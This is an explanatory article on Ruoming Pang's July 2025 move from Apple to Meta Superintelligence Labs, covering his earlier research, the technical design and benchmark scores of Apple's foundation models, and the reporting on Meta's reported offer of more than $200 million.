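# Ruoming Pang's July 2025 move from Apple to Meta Superintelligence Labs

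## Pang, Apple and Meta before July 2025

In July 2025 Ruoming Pang left Apple to join Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced to staff a week before news of Pang's move broke. At Apple, Pang had led the team that trained the language models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. The press reported that Meta's pay package for him was worth more than $200 million over several years. He left for OpenAI after about seven months.

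Gurman (2025) broke the news of Pang's move for Bloomberg on 7 July in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree*, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Meta declined to comment, and neither Apple nor Pang immediately responded. Much of what outsiders know about Apple's AI organisation at the time comes from the same article. Pang's earlier career is better documented, through his dissertation and a series of research papers that list his employer.

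### Foundation models and the people who train them

A foundation model is a large model that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Such a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. With further training, which takes much less computation, the same model can summarise an e-mail, rewrite a paragraph or answer a question. Apple used the models from Pang's group to summarise e-mails and web articles, create Genmoji (custom emoji that a user describes in words) and sort notifications by priority.

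Few people have led the training of such a model, mainly because of what it costs. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, so even rich companies do few of them. The business magazine Fortune (2025) put Meta's planned spending on AI data centres at $64 billion to $72 billion for 2025. The leader of a run has to choose the model's design and data mixture from trials on smaller models, without knowing how the large one will turn out, and then keep the hardware and software working together until the run finishes. Engineers learn much of this by doing it, and they can do so at only a handful of companies.

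On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg sent staff a list of 11 recruits, which gives some idea of where Meta looked. Seven had built models at OpenAI, two had worked on Google's Gemini and one came from Anthropic. The eleventh, Johan Schalkwyk, was a former Google Fellow who had gone on to the voice start-up Sesame. The list covers only recruits Meta wanted to show off, not the whole field. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, also described experienced leaders of large-scale AI systems as scarce, but gave no count.

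### Pang's career before Apple

Pang earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a master's at the University of Southern California (USC) and a doctorate at Princeton, according to Business Today. USC Viterbi's *AI talent race* (2026), a news item from USC's engineering school, also identifies Pang as an alumnus. Princeton University's *Reports for Author "Pang, Ruoming"*, a catalogue page, lists the 2008 doctoral thesis and a July 2002 report on writing software that withstands denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker overloads a server.

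The thesis, *Towards Understanding Application Semantics of Network Traffic* (Pang, 2008), presents tools for analysing the requests, replies and error codes that programs send each other over a network. Most earlier work had measured only how the bits moved. One of Pang's tools, binpac, is a language for writing the parsers this analysis requires. Another removes identifying details from recorded traffic so that researchers can share it. In the acknowledgements, Pang thanked the computer scientist Brian Kernighan for nagging him about the thesis "whenever we meet at Google", so he was evidently spending time at the company before he had the degree. This fits The Org's directory profile, *Ruoming Pang*, which lists him at Google from July 2006 to August 2021.

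His best-documented work from the first part of that period is Zanzibar, the system that decides who may open what across Google's products. Business Today describes Pang as a co-founder of the project and dates his part in it to 2012–2017. When someone opens a shared file in Drive or a private video on YouTube, Zanzibar checks whether they have permission, using stored access control lists that record who may do what with each item. It has to do this quickly all over the world while keeping track of the order in which permissions and content change. If a user removes a colleague from a folder and then adds a confidential document to it, a server working from an out-of-date list could let the colleague open the document. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that respects the order of such changes while holding trillions of lists and answering millions of requests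 per second. Over three years of use, the system answered 95% of requests in less than 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time. Pang is the first of the paper's 14 authors.

By then he was also working on speech recognition, which was closer to what he would do at Apple. *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices* (He, Sainath and colleagues, 2018), which Pang co-wrote, replaced the usual chain of separate components with a single neural network that turns sound into characters while the user is still speaking. Google put the network into its phone keyboard the following spring. Schalkwyk (2019) explained in *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* that the older production system searched a graph of almost 2 gigabytes, which was too big for a phone, so it needed a connection to Google's servers. The new network matched its accuracy at 450 megabytes.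 Storing the network's numbers at lower precision, among other techniques, reduced that to 80 megabytes, and the recogniser then ran faster than real time on a single processor core. Schalkwyk, whom Meta hired in 2025, credited Pang in the acknowledgements.

A year later, in *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model...*, Pang, Bruguier and colleagues (2020) added a second network that rescored the first one's output. Together, the two networks beat a conventional recogniser on both accuracy and delay. Shrinking a capable model to fit on a phone was also a large part of what Apple needed from its foundation models team.

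The best known of the speech papers, *Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020), combines self-attention and convolution in one building block of a neural network. Self-attention, which is central to the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, relates every part of a sequence to every other part but is weaker at picking up fine local detail. Convolution, long used in image recognition, is good at picking up local detail but weaker at relating distant parts. In each block, the signal passes through self-attention and then convolution, with a simpler "feed-forward" layer, weighted by half, before and after the pair. The researchers tested the design on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded English speech, and measured the word error rate, which counts the words a system gets wrong, misses or inserts as a share of the words spoken. With a separate language model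 added, their largest version reached 1.9% on the clean recordings and 3.9% on the harder ones, the best published results at the time.

Without a language model, a mid-sized version with about 31 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did better than an earlier Transformer system with 139 million. When Gulati and colleagues converted their block step by step back into an ordinary Transformer block of the same size, the error rate on the harder recordings rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. They judged the convolution to be the most important difference between the two blocks.

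Pang is the last of the paper's 11 authors, a place that in machine learning often goes to a senior member of the group, though the paper doesn't specify who did what. His contribution to Lingvo, the Google software in which Gulati and colleagues built their models, is also unclear. The Org credits him with co-developing it, and the reference list in *SequenceLayers* (2025), a later paper on software for similar networks, includes him among Lingvo's roughly 90 authors. The papers do show that he had worked on very large distributed systems and neural networks for sequences, two fields that the training of foundation models draws on.

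Apple hired Pang from Google, as some news outlets have reported. The Zanzibar and Conformer papers and the 2018 speech paper all give Pang's affiliation as Google. Other outlets have written Google DeepMind, but that name dates from April 2023, when Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind. Pang had been at Apple for about 20 months by then. Gurman's "Alphabet" is also correct, since Alphabet is Google's parent company.

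The Org lists Pang at Apple from August 2021 to July 2025, slightly less than four years, but Business Today reports that Pang led the foundation models team for more than four years.

By July 2025, several of Pang's Google co-authors had joined Apple or signed with Meta. Zhifeng Chen, who worked on Zanzibar and Lingvo, and Chung-Cheng Chiu, a co-author of the Conformer paper, were both on Pang's team at Apple. Jiahui Yu, another Conformer co-author, had gone to OpenAI and then signed with Meta less than two weeks before the news about Pang. These connections don't establish who recruited whom.

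### Meta in spring 2025

Meta had the money to train foundation models, but its own had fallen behind. Fortune said Llama 4, the latest family, had underperformed expectations. Critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures to make the models look more competitive, and the company repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. Meta had not yet released a "reasoning" model, one that works through intermediate steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had. Important Llama researchers had left for competitors. Fortune drafted this summary with generative AI and had an editor check it, so the text of Zuckerberg's memo, which the article printed in full, is more reliable.

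Zuckerberg first tried to buy whole companies. According to Fortune, Meta approached Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the AI search company Perplexity, but both turned it down. Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, instead accepted a $14.3 billion investment from Meta, and its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, later confirmed the outline of the deal in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). She called the stake a "minority investment" and included it in the $15.1 billion that Meta had put into unlisted companies and similar holdings that quarter. She did not give a separate price for the Scale stake, but the total is consistent with the reported $14.3 billion.

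On Monday 30 June Zuckerberg told staff how MSL would be organised. It would include the teams that built the Llama models, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, along with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would lead it with him and run AI products and applied research. Work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 would continue, while the new lab aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

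The founding of MSL is among the best-documented facts in this story. Bloomberg's reporters also reviewed the memo and wrote about it the same day in *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Zuckerberg repeated the main points publicly on the investor call of 30 July. By then MSL had a third leader, its chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. Zuckerberg also told investors that he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

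He did much of the recruiting himself. In the memo he wrote that he had spent the past few months meeting people at Meta, other AI labs and start-ups to put together a small founding group. A month later he told investors that he had spent "a lot of time building this team this quarter". On that call he said he pitched recruits on computing power and an audience: one data-centre cluster due in 2026 would draw more than a gigawatt, a second could grow to five gigawatts, and billions of people already used Meta's apps.

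Pay was the other attraction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of signing bonuses of up to $100 million, but he was losing staff to Meta and had an interest in how the offers were seen. Fortune carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that four OpenAI researchers, including Yu and Zhao, had signed on Friday 27 June. Zuckerberg named all four in his memo three days later and promised more arrivals in the coming weeks.

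### Apple in the same months

Apple had announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024. The public response was poor, Gurman reported, and Apple repeatedly delayed new features for Siri, its voice assistant. Earlier in 2025, Apple had responded by sidelining John Giannandrea, the senior vice president in charge of AI. He lost control of Siri, robotics, the group behind Core ML (Apple's software for running machine-learning models on its devices) and other teams close to consumer products, but kept the research arm. Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, and Mike Rockwell, who had helped create the Vision Pro headset and now led Siri engineering, took over most of Apple's AI strategy.

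Pang's team stayed under Giannandrea. It had about 100 people and few managers, and most of its engineers reported directly to Pang. Pang reported to Daphne Luong, a top deputy who reported to Giannandrea.

After the reorganisation, Pang's group was building models for a new version of Siri, the product that needed them most, but Rockwell and Federighi now ran Siri, and they were outside Pang's chain of command. The new leadership was also considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the new Siri.

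At its annual developers' conference in June, Apple opened the team's models to outside app developers for the first time, so they could build them into their own iPhone and iPad apps. Apple's own AI otherwise played a small part in the event, mostly translating calls and text messages, and several other new AI features relied on partners such as OpenAI and Google. Tom Gunter, one of Pang's top deputies, left Apple the same month.

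This account of Apple's organisation comes almost entirely from Gurman. He stated the reporting lines and Giannandrea's losses as fact without saying how he knew them, and Apple had not commented when the article appeared.

### Timeline

- **August 2021:** Pang leaves Google for Apple.
- **June 2024:** Apple announces Apple Intelligence.
- **First half of 2025:** Apple takes Siri and other product teams away from Giannandrea.
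- **Second quarter of 2025:** Meta invests $14.3 billion in Scale AI.
- **June 2025:** Apple opens its models to outside developers.
- **27 June 2025:** Four OpenAI researchers sign with Meta.
- **30 June 2025:** Zuckerberg announces MSL to Meta's staff.
- **7 July 2025:** Bloomberg reports that Pang is leaving Apple for Meta.
- **30 July 2025:** Zuckerberg presents MSL and its leaders to investors.
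- **February 2026:** Pang leaves Meta for OpenAI.

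## What Apple's papers show about the models Pang's team built

Apple published two technical reports on the models Pang's team trained. One came out in July 2024, the month after Apple announced Apple Intelligence, and the other on 17 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported that Pang was leaving. Members of the team also wrote papers about their training software and about the design of the server model, the larger model that runs in Apple's data centres. These papers are the best public evidence of the technical work Pang led. But Apple's staff wrote them and chose the tests, and outsiders did not manage to benchmark the server model until the following winter.

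### The 2024 models

Apple (2024) introduced two language models in a blog post in June 2024. The on-device model had about 3 billion parameters and ran on the user's phone or computer. The server model ran on Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed to handle AI requests without being able to read users' data. On 11 June, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted Apple's main claims that the on-device model outperformed several larger ones, including Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and that the server model was comparable to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, so even by Apple's account, its server model started some way behind the leading models.

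Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the details on 29 July in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. Both models were "dense" Transformers, which use every parameter to process every token (a word or a piece of one). Apple trained the server model from scratch on 6.3 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

The team made the on-device model by shrinking a 6.4-billion-parameter model it had already trained. It used another 188 billion tokens to learn which parts of the feed-forward layers to cut, which left 26 layers and 2.73 billion parameters. The team then trained this smaller network on 6.3 trillion tokens using distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model. The teacher's top prediction for the next token made up 90% of the training target, and the actual next token made up the other 10%. Distillation raised the model's score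 by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and by about 3% on a test of school mathematics. Starting from the cut-down network instead of from scratch improved results by 0% to 2%.

### Fitting the 2025 model onto a phone

In the second report, subtitled *Tech Report 2025*, Apple (2025) kept the on-device model at about 3 billion parameters and focused on reducing memory use and increasing speed. A language model on a phone needs memory mainly for its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, and for a store of attention data called the key-value cache.

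The cache exists because a model writes one token at a time. In each layer, the attention step computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. To choose the next token, the model compares the current token with all the earlier keys to measure each one's relevance, then mixes the corresponding values in proportion. Recomputing the keys and values at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in the cache, which grows with the text. In the 2024 on-device model, each of the 26 layers had eight sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so one token added 26 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 53,248 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a text of 4,096 tokens would take up about 436 megabytes.

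For the 2025 model, Apple divided the layers into two blocks, with 62.5% in the first and 37.5% in the second. The first block produces keys and values as before. The second uses those from the first block's final layer, according to a June blog post (Apple, 2025). This shrinks the cache by 37.5%, which would bring the 436 megabytes in the example down to about 273. Apple also stored each cached number in 8 bits, which would halve that.

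Sharing the cache also saves time. Before a model generates an answer, it processes the whole prompt, mainly to fill the cache. The second block adds nothing to the cache, so the model can skip that block while processing the prompt, and the first word of the answer appears about 37.5% sooner. Apple credited earlier work for both ideas, including a method from the cloud company Snowflake. It did not report how cache sharing alone affected quality.

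The saving on the weights is larger. Storing 3 billion weights takes 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits each. The real model needs somewhat more than that, because Apple kept the table that converts tokens into numbers at 4 bits and added small correction layers.

Two bits can represent only four different values. If engineers train a model normally and then round every weight to one of four levels, they lose most of the fine differences that the model has learned. Apple instead simulated the rounding during training, so that the model learned to work with coarse weights. For each weight W, the software computes a rounded version W′:

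W′ = s × (clamp(round(W/s + z), qmin, qmax) − z)

Here, s is the spacing between levels, and z shifts the levels up or down. The clamp replaces any value below qmin with qmin and any value above qmax with qmax. Apple's four levels were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the spacing, which the formula gives if z is 0.5 and the range runs from −1 to 2. Suppose the spacing is 0.02. A weight of 0.013 divided by 0.02 is 0.65, and adding 0.5 gives 1.15, which rounds to 1. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by 0.02 then gives 0.01. A weight of 0.05 is above the highest level, so it becomes 0.03. Apple found that these balanced levels made training smoother than levels at −2, −1, 0 and 1 times the spacing.

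Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Rounding interferes with this because a tiny adjustment usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged, so the error stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Apple used a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator, in which the software keeps the unrounded weights and calculates the adjustments as if the rounding step were not there.

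Engineers usually derive the spacing between levels from the largest weight, but a single outlier can then spread the levels so far apart that nearly all the other weights are rounded to the middle two. Apple started with an estimate based on the bulk of the weights and let the training process adjust the spacing.

Compression still lowered the on-device model's scores. Going from 16 bits to 2 bits reduced its MMLU score from 67.8 to 64.4 and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple compressed the server model less, to about 3.56 bits per weight, and its MMLU score fell only from 80.0 to 79.2, while its IFEval score rose slightly. To compress the server model, Apple used a format designed for image textures, which packs a block of 36 weights into 128 bits. Apple's graphics processors have built-in circuits for unpacking this format, so the method would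 not carry over directly to a company that runs its models on other hardware.

### Parallel tracks in the server model

For its 2025 server model, Apple replaced the dense design with a mixture of experts. In an ordinary Transformer layer, every token passes through attention and then through one feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Apple put experts in every other layer. It did not publish the number of experts or parameters, but it described the model as comparable in total and active size to Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

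A model of this size runs on several chips. The usual method, tensor parallelism, divides the arithmetic within each layer among them. Each chip then has only part of the result, so the chips have to exchange and add up their parts before the next step can begin. This happens twice per layer, after the attention step and after the feed-forward step, so a model with L layers has 2L synchronisation points for every token it writes. The chips may sit idle while the data travel. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026), a study of models running on several graphics processors, put communication between the processors at up to 30–40% of the delay in generating text.

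Apple's team divided the model into several smaller Transformers, called tracks, which run in parallel. Each track works through D layers on its own before the tracks combine their results. For a model of L layers, this reduces the number of synchronisation points from 2L to L/D. With D = 4, a 48-layer model needs 12 synchronisation points instead of 96. Every token passes through every track, and each expert belongs to a single track, so the routers do not send tokens between tracks.

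Apple's report mentions lower delay but gives no times. *Parallel Track Transformers* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes work done at Apple and lists Pang as the last author, provides some measurements. It compares dense models of 30 billion parameters with and without tracks on eight Nvidia H100 processors. With D = 4 and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model with tracks produced the first token 22% sooner and later tokens about 8% faster in one of the two serving programs tested. Across all settings, the paper reports time savings of 15–30% for the first token and 2–12% for later ones. Tokens per second rose by up to 31.9% in some workloads but fell by about 7% in the worst case.

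A model may get worse if its tracks work alone for too long. This happened at 6 billion parameters, where the MMLU score dropped from 56.0% for the dense model to 51.4% with D = 4 and 36.0% with D = 8. At 30 billion parameters, the dense model scored 63.0%, against 60.2% and 61.5% for the same two settings. The design therefore seems to suit large models, although Wang and colleagues trained theirs on at most 800 billion tokens, a small fraction of what Apple used for its products. They also took their timings on Nvidia hardware, using models without experts, so the timings don't measure how much delay Apple saved on its own servers.

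### AXLearn and the training runs

Apple trained the 2025 server model on 13.4 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of Google's newer TPU v5p chips. By its own figures, 93% of the run was productive despite interruptions. The software behind both generations of models is AXLearn, which the company has released as open source. (Whether to release the models as openly was a matter of dispute inside Apple.)

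Apple built its AXLearn software so that its engineers could try new model designs without rewriting much code, and so that the company would not depend on one chip supplier (Lee, Lan and colleagues, *AXLearn*, 2025). The software runs on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

AXLearn describes a model as a tree of self-contained modules, none of which depends on how the others work inside, so that designs are easy to change. A script of about ten lines turns a dense model into a mixture of experts by going through the tree and replacing each feed-forward module with an expert module. Apple's engineers used the same script in more than 1,000 experiments. Lee and colleagues estimated that the change would take 4,000 lines in DeepSpeed, a rival system, for a company with 20 model variants. The estimate is only a rough guide because they devised the measure themselves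 and assumed the number of variants.

Pang has a more direct connection to the hardware goal because he co-authored GSPMD, a Google method that AXLearn came to rely on. Work on AXLearn began in late 2021, a few months after he joined Apple, and used PyTorch, a framework that originated at Meta. The engineers found that they had to rewrite parts of a model whenever they changed how it was divided among chips. They then rebuilt the system around GSPMD, in which a compiler works out how to divide the calculation and adds the communication between chips automatically.

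This flexibility makes AXLearn somewhat slower on Nvidia's hardware. Lee and colleagues measured the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance used for the model's own arithmetic. AXLearn reached 40.0% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 512 H100 processors, compared with 47.2% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. On Google's TPUs, AXLearn reached 68.0%, compared with 64.4% for Google's MaxText. On Trainium, it reached 25.0%, and none of the other systems ran there.

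Large runs also have to recover when machines break. In one production job on 32,768 TPUs, four times as many chips as Apple used for the 2025 server model, AXLearn replaced failed hardware with spares within four minutes and restored the last saved state nine minutes later. Including the work lost since that save, the failure wasted 21 minutes, or nearly 11,500 chip-hours. Lee and colleagues also described scaling a 150-billion-parameter production model to 32,768 chips, but did not say what Apple used it for.

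For the 2025 on-device model, the team trained a small dense model on about 14 trillion tokens. It then expanded a copy into a mixture of 64 experts, using 1 trillion more tokens, and used the expanded model as a teacher for the last tenth of the small model's training. Apple reported that this cut the cost of training the teacher by 90%.

### Apple's own scores

Apple compared its 2025 models with others on MMLU, on a multilingual version called MMMLU, and on MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages. It tested rival models with their "thinking" modes off.

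| Model | MMLU | MGSM | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple on-device** | 67.85 | 74.91 | 60.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.37 | 64.80 | 56.53 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.10 | 82.97 | 66.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.81 | 74.74 | 56.71 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 57.84 | 77.77 | 50.93 |
| **Apple server** | 80.20 | 87.09 | 74.60 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84.88 | 90.34 | 80.24 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 87.52 | 92.00 | 82.95 |
| GPT-4o | 85.70 | 90.30 | 84.00 |

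The on-device model did well for its size. On all three tests, it beat Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B but lost to the newer and larger Qwen-3-4B. Apple wrote that the model also beat Google's Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, but Apple's table shows Gemma nearly three points ahead. The model's MMLU score of 67.85 matches the score of its 16-bit version. The compressed version, the kind that runs on a phone, scored 64.4, below the Qwen-2.5-3B figure in the table.

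The server model trailed all three of its rivals on every test. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the closest in size, led it by three to six points. Apple nevertheless wrote in the report's summary that both its models matched or surpassed open models of comparable size "in public benchmarks and human evaluations". The table doesn't support the benchmark part of that claim for the server model.

The models fared better in human evaluations, in which graders saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Apple reported that on text its server model did better than Llama 4 Scout but worse than Qwen-3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The on-device model did better than Qwen-2.5-3B and about as well as Qwen-3-4B. On questions about images, graders preferred the on-device model to Qwen-2.5-VL-3B more than half the time and judged it worse 27% of the time, according to *Apple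 Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The server model did worse on images than both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. Apple gave neither the number of prompts nor the number of graders. Such judgements are also partly a matter of taste. When Apple checked the preference data it used for training, graders disagreed on about 20–30% of it.

### Independent tests of the server model

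Apple gives outsiders no direct way to test the server model with their own questions. Its apps send the model set tasks, such as summarising an e-mail. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) turned off security protections on a Mac, worked out how the software sends requests to Apple's servers and built their own chat program. Apple limits how many requests a device can make, so they collected more than 60 access tokens from devices in their laboratory. They put the total at over 40,000 requests in the slides for a June 2026 conference talk.

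They ran MMLU on the server model between December 2025 and early March 2026 with two kinds of prompt. With the "five-shot" prompt, the model saw five questions with answers before answering a new one, and it scored noticeably below Apple's published figures. With the "zero-shot chain-of-thought" prompt, it saw no examples but reasoned step by step before answering, and its score was between Apple's 2024 figure and the 80.20 of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at the top of the public leaderboard they used, was ahead of their results by 16.7% to 22.8%. If the two ends of that range reflect the two prompts, the choice of prompt alone made a difference of about six points.

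Apple used five-shot prompts in 2024. In 2025 it named its testing software, OpenAI's Simple-Evals, but did not specify its prompting method. By default, Simple-Evals prompts models to reason step by step without giving them examples, so the chain-of-thought result is probably the fairer comparison with the 2025 figure. On that comparison, the shortfall is smaller than Apple's reported gain from 2024 to 2025.

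Dittmar and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the differences. They may have used a different version of MMLU, different settings or a different style of prompt than Apple did, or the deployed model may not have been quite the one Apple benchmarked. They suspected several causes and thought the settings mattered most. Compression explains little, since it lowered the server model's score by less than a point in Apple's own tests. They also tested the model as a general chatbot, whereas Apple adds task-specific layers for its features, so a low MMLU score doesn't necessarily mean poor e-mail summaries. The tests began five months after Pang left, and although the researchers saw no change in the model during testing, they could not know what Apple had changed before then.

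On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer choices, the gap between Apple's model and the leading models was wider. On engineering, physics and chemistry questions, Apple's model tended to get stuck in endless loops of reasoning, give garbled answers or give none. When it got stuck in a loop, the typical wait was 22 seconds. The best models have since moved further ahead. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first in September, with 92.38%. Apple has announced successors that it distilled from Google's Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

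### Pang's place among the authors

The 2024 report lists more than 150 authors, starting with Tom Gunter, Zirui Wang, Chong Wang and Pang. The remaining names are in groups, each alphabetical by first name. Apple evidently set the first four apart, but it did not explain how their roles differed.

The 2025 report reveals even less, because Apple listed its hundreds of contributors, including Pang, in random order. Later researchers name different first authors when they cite it. Wang and colleagues credit "Zhou et al.", while Dittmar and colleagues credit "Ethan Li et al."

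Pang's role is a little clearer from the papers with shorter author lists. He is listed last of 11 authors on the parallel-track paper and last on the AXLearn paper, where he is also the corresponding author, the person to contact about the work. As on the Conformer paper, last place may only mark seniority, which would fit Gurman's report that Pang ran the team. The AXLearn paper also thanks Daphne Luong, whom Gurman named as Pang's manager, for "leadership support". But its first authors are Mark Lee and Chang Lan, and it marks four others, not including Pang, as core authors. Chong Wang is both first and corresponding author on the parallel-track paper, so that design may owe more to Wang than to Pang.

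None of these papers records who proposed an idea, who made it work or who decided to put it into a product. AXLearn's public code history doesn't show this either, because it lists who submitted each change, and someone else may have designed it. Pang's link to GSPMD is more specific, since he had worked on the method at Google before Apple's engineers built their software on it, though he was one of 16 authors on the paper.

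## What was reported about the offer of more than $200 million

Almost everything the public knows about Pang's pay comes from two Bloomberg stories published on 7 and 9 July 2025, in which unnamed people described Meta's offer. Neither Meta nor Apple has given a figure, and the contract is not public. Dozens of outlets repeated the stories, and several made mistakes that still circulate.

### The two Bloomberg stories

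On Monday 7 July, Gurman reported that Meta had offered Pang a package worth "tens of millions of dollars per year". He didn't give a total or the length of the contract. Reuters' *Apple's Top AI Exec Ruoming Pang Poached by Meta* (2025) repeated the story the same day but gave the sum only as "millions of dollars per year".

At least one other newsroom had its own source. OODA Loop's *Meta Hires Top Apple AI Expert, Continuing Zuckerberg's Recruitment Push* quotes the opening of another outlet's article, which credits Bloomberg with the news but cites "a person familiar with the hire" for a package in the tens of millions of dollars. That person may also have been one of Bloomberg's sources.

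Two days later, Gurman and a colleague, Riley Griffin, reported that the total was more than $200 million over several years. According to the opening of their story, which The Japan Times carried, the package was in line with those of other major MSL hires. Apple did not try to match it.

The new figure is compatible with the old one, though AppleInsider presented it as a jump. Spread over four years, $200 million is $50 million a year, and over six years it is about $33 million a year, both of which are "tens of millions". The second story probably gave a total that the first had left out, and nothing in it suggests that Meta raised its offer in between.

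Bloomberg's sources also said Apple let Pang go without a counter-offer because the package far exceeded what it paid any of its leaders except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Matching it would have meant paying Pang more than the two executives directly above him. Apple did not give a reason for not making a counter-offer.

### Who confirmed what

On 8 July, Shibu wrote in the business magazine Entrepreneur that Meta had confirmed the hire to Bloomberg "late Monday" (*Meta Poaches Top Apple Executive With Compensation Offer*, 2025). Shibu repeated this two days later in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* (2025). But the version of Gurman's article that Fortune published at 6:21 p.m. Eastern time that Monday states that Meta declined to comment.

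Meta could have changed its answer later in the evening, but Shibu named no spokesperson and quoted no statement. 21CTO's *Why Meta Is Offering Over $200M to Top AI Engineers*, a detailed retelling of Bloomberg's second story, also reports that Meta declined to comment, so that version is better supported. The hire is certain either way, because Pang went on to work at Meta. The difference matters more for the money, since a reader of Entrepreneur might suppose that Meta had also confirmed the figure, which even Shibu attributed only to Bloomberg's sources.

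No named person has confirmed the figure of more than $200 million. Bloomberg correctly reported the move before anyone announced it, which suggests that its sources were close to the deal. But people who know what a recruit earns often have an interest in the number that gets reported. For example, a recruiter may want other candidates to hear a high one. Many later articles give the same figure, but they credit Bloomberg, so they don't make it more certain.

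### Salary, signing bonus and shares

Bloomberg, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*, reported that MSL packages consisted of a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. The quoted passage describes MSL recruits in general and does not mention Pang. MacRumors (2025) reasonably applied the same structure to his offer. Wccftech pointed out that Bloomberg gave no percentages for the parts.

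The salary and the signing bonus are cash. Bloomberg's sources said that Meta might pay a larger bonus to someone who had to give up valuable start-up shares. Pang came from a listed company, but he may have given up unvested Apple shares. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Meta's offers that summer included compensation for equity that recruits forfeited at their old employers. Part of the $200 million may therefore have replaced money Pang would have received by staying at Apple.

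A company usually promises an employee a fixed number of shares and hands them over in instalments, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves early normally loses any shares that have not vested. Because the number is fixed, the value of the shares rises and falls with the share price until the employee sells.

Meta also often made vesting depend on a target, such as a minimum percentage rise in its share price over a set number of years, according to 21CTO. If the price rose too little, even an employee who had stayed would receive no shares from the instalment tied to the target. TipRanks summarised Bloomberg's sources as saying that recruits might not receive all the money if they left early or the stock performed poorly. It is unknown which targets, if any, applied to Pang.

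Accounts also differ on how long vesting takes. The Donut's *How Meta is structuring its AI mega-deals* (2025) puts it at "typically four" years. AppleInsider reported that the shares would take longer than the usual four years to vest, while 21CTO and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article, said only that they might. All four were describing Bloomberg's reporting. The cautious wording best fits the other offers reported that summer, some of which ran for four years and one for at least six. No one has reported Pang's own term more precisely than Bloomberg's "several years."

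### Two common errors

TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* and Wccftech both called the whole sum a signing bonus. A signing bonus is cash for joining, and Bloomberg reported that the bonus was only one part of a package made up mostly of shares. TweakTown's summary contradicts itself by describing a "$200 million signing bonus, including salary and stock options". The mistake makes the deal look much safer for Pang and much riskier for Meta than it was.

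9to5Mac and AppleInsider made a different mistake when they wrote that the package exceeded even Cook's pay. Bloomberg had written that it far exceeded pay for Apple's leaders *other than* Cook. Shibu puts Cook's 2024 pay at $74.6 million: $3 million in salary, $58.1 million in stock awards, $12 million in cash incentives and $1.5 million in other compensation. At $50 million a year, Pang would have earned about two-thirds of that. A four-year package would have to total about $298 million to match Cook's 2024 pay each year.

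The error probably came from comparing Pang's total for several years with Cook's total for one year. *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a lower figure for Cook, $63 million, which is still more than $50 million.

### What someone who leaves early would keep

Pang left Meta after about seven months, so how much of the $200 million he received depends heavily on unpublished terms. The following example uses invented terms.

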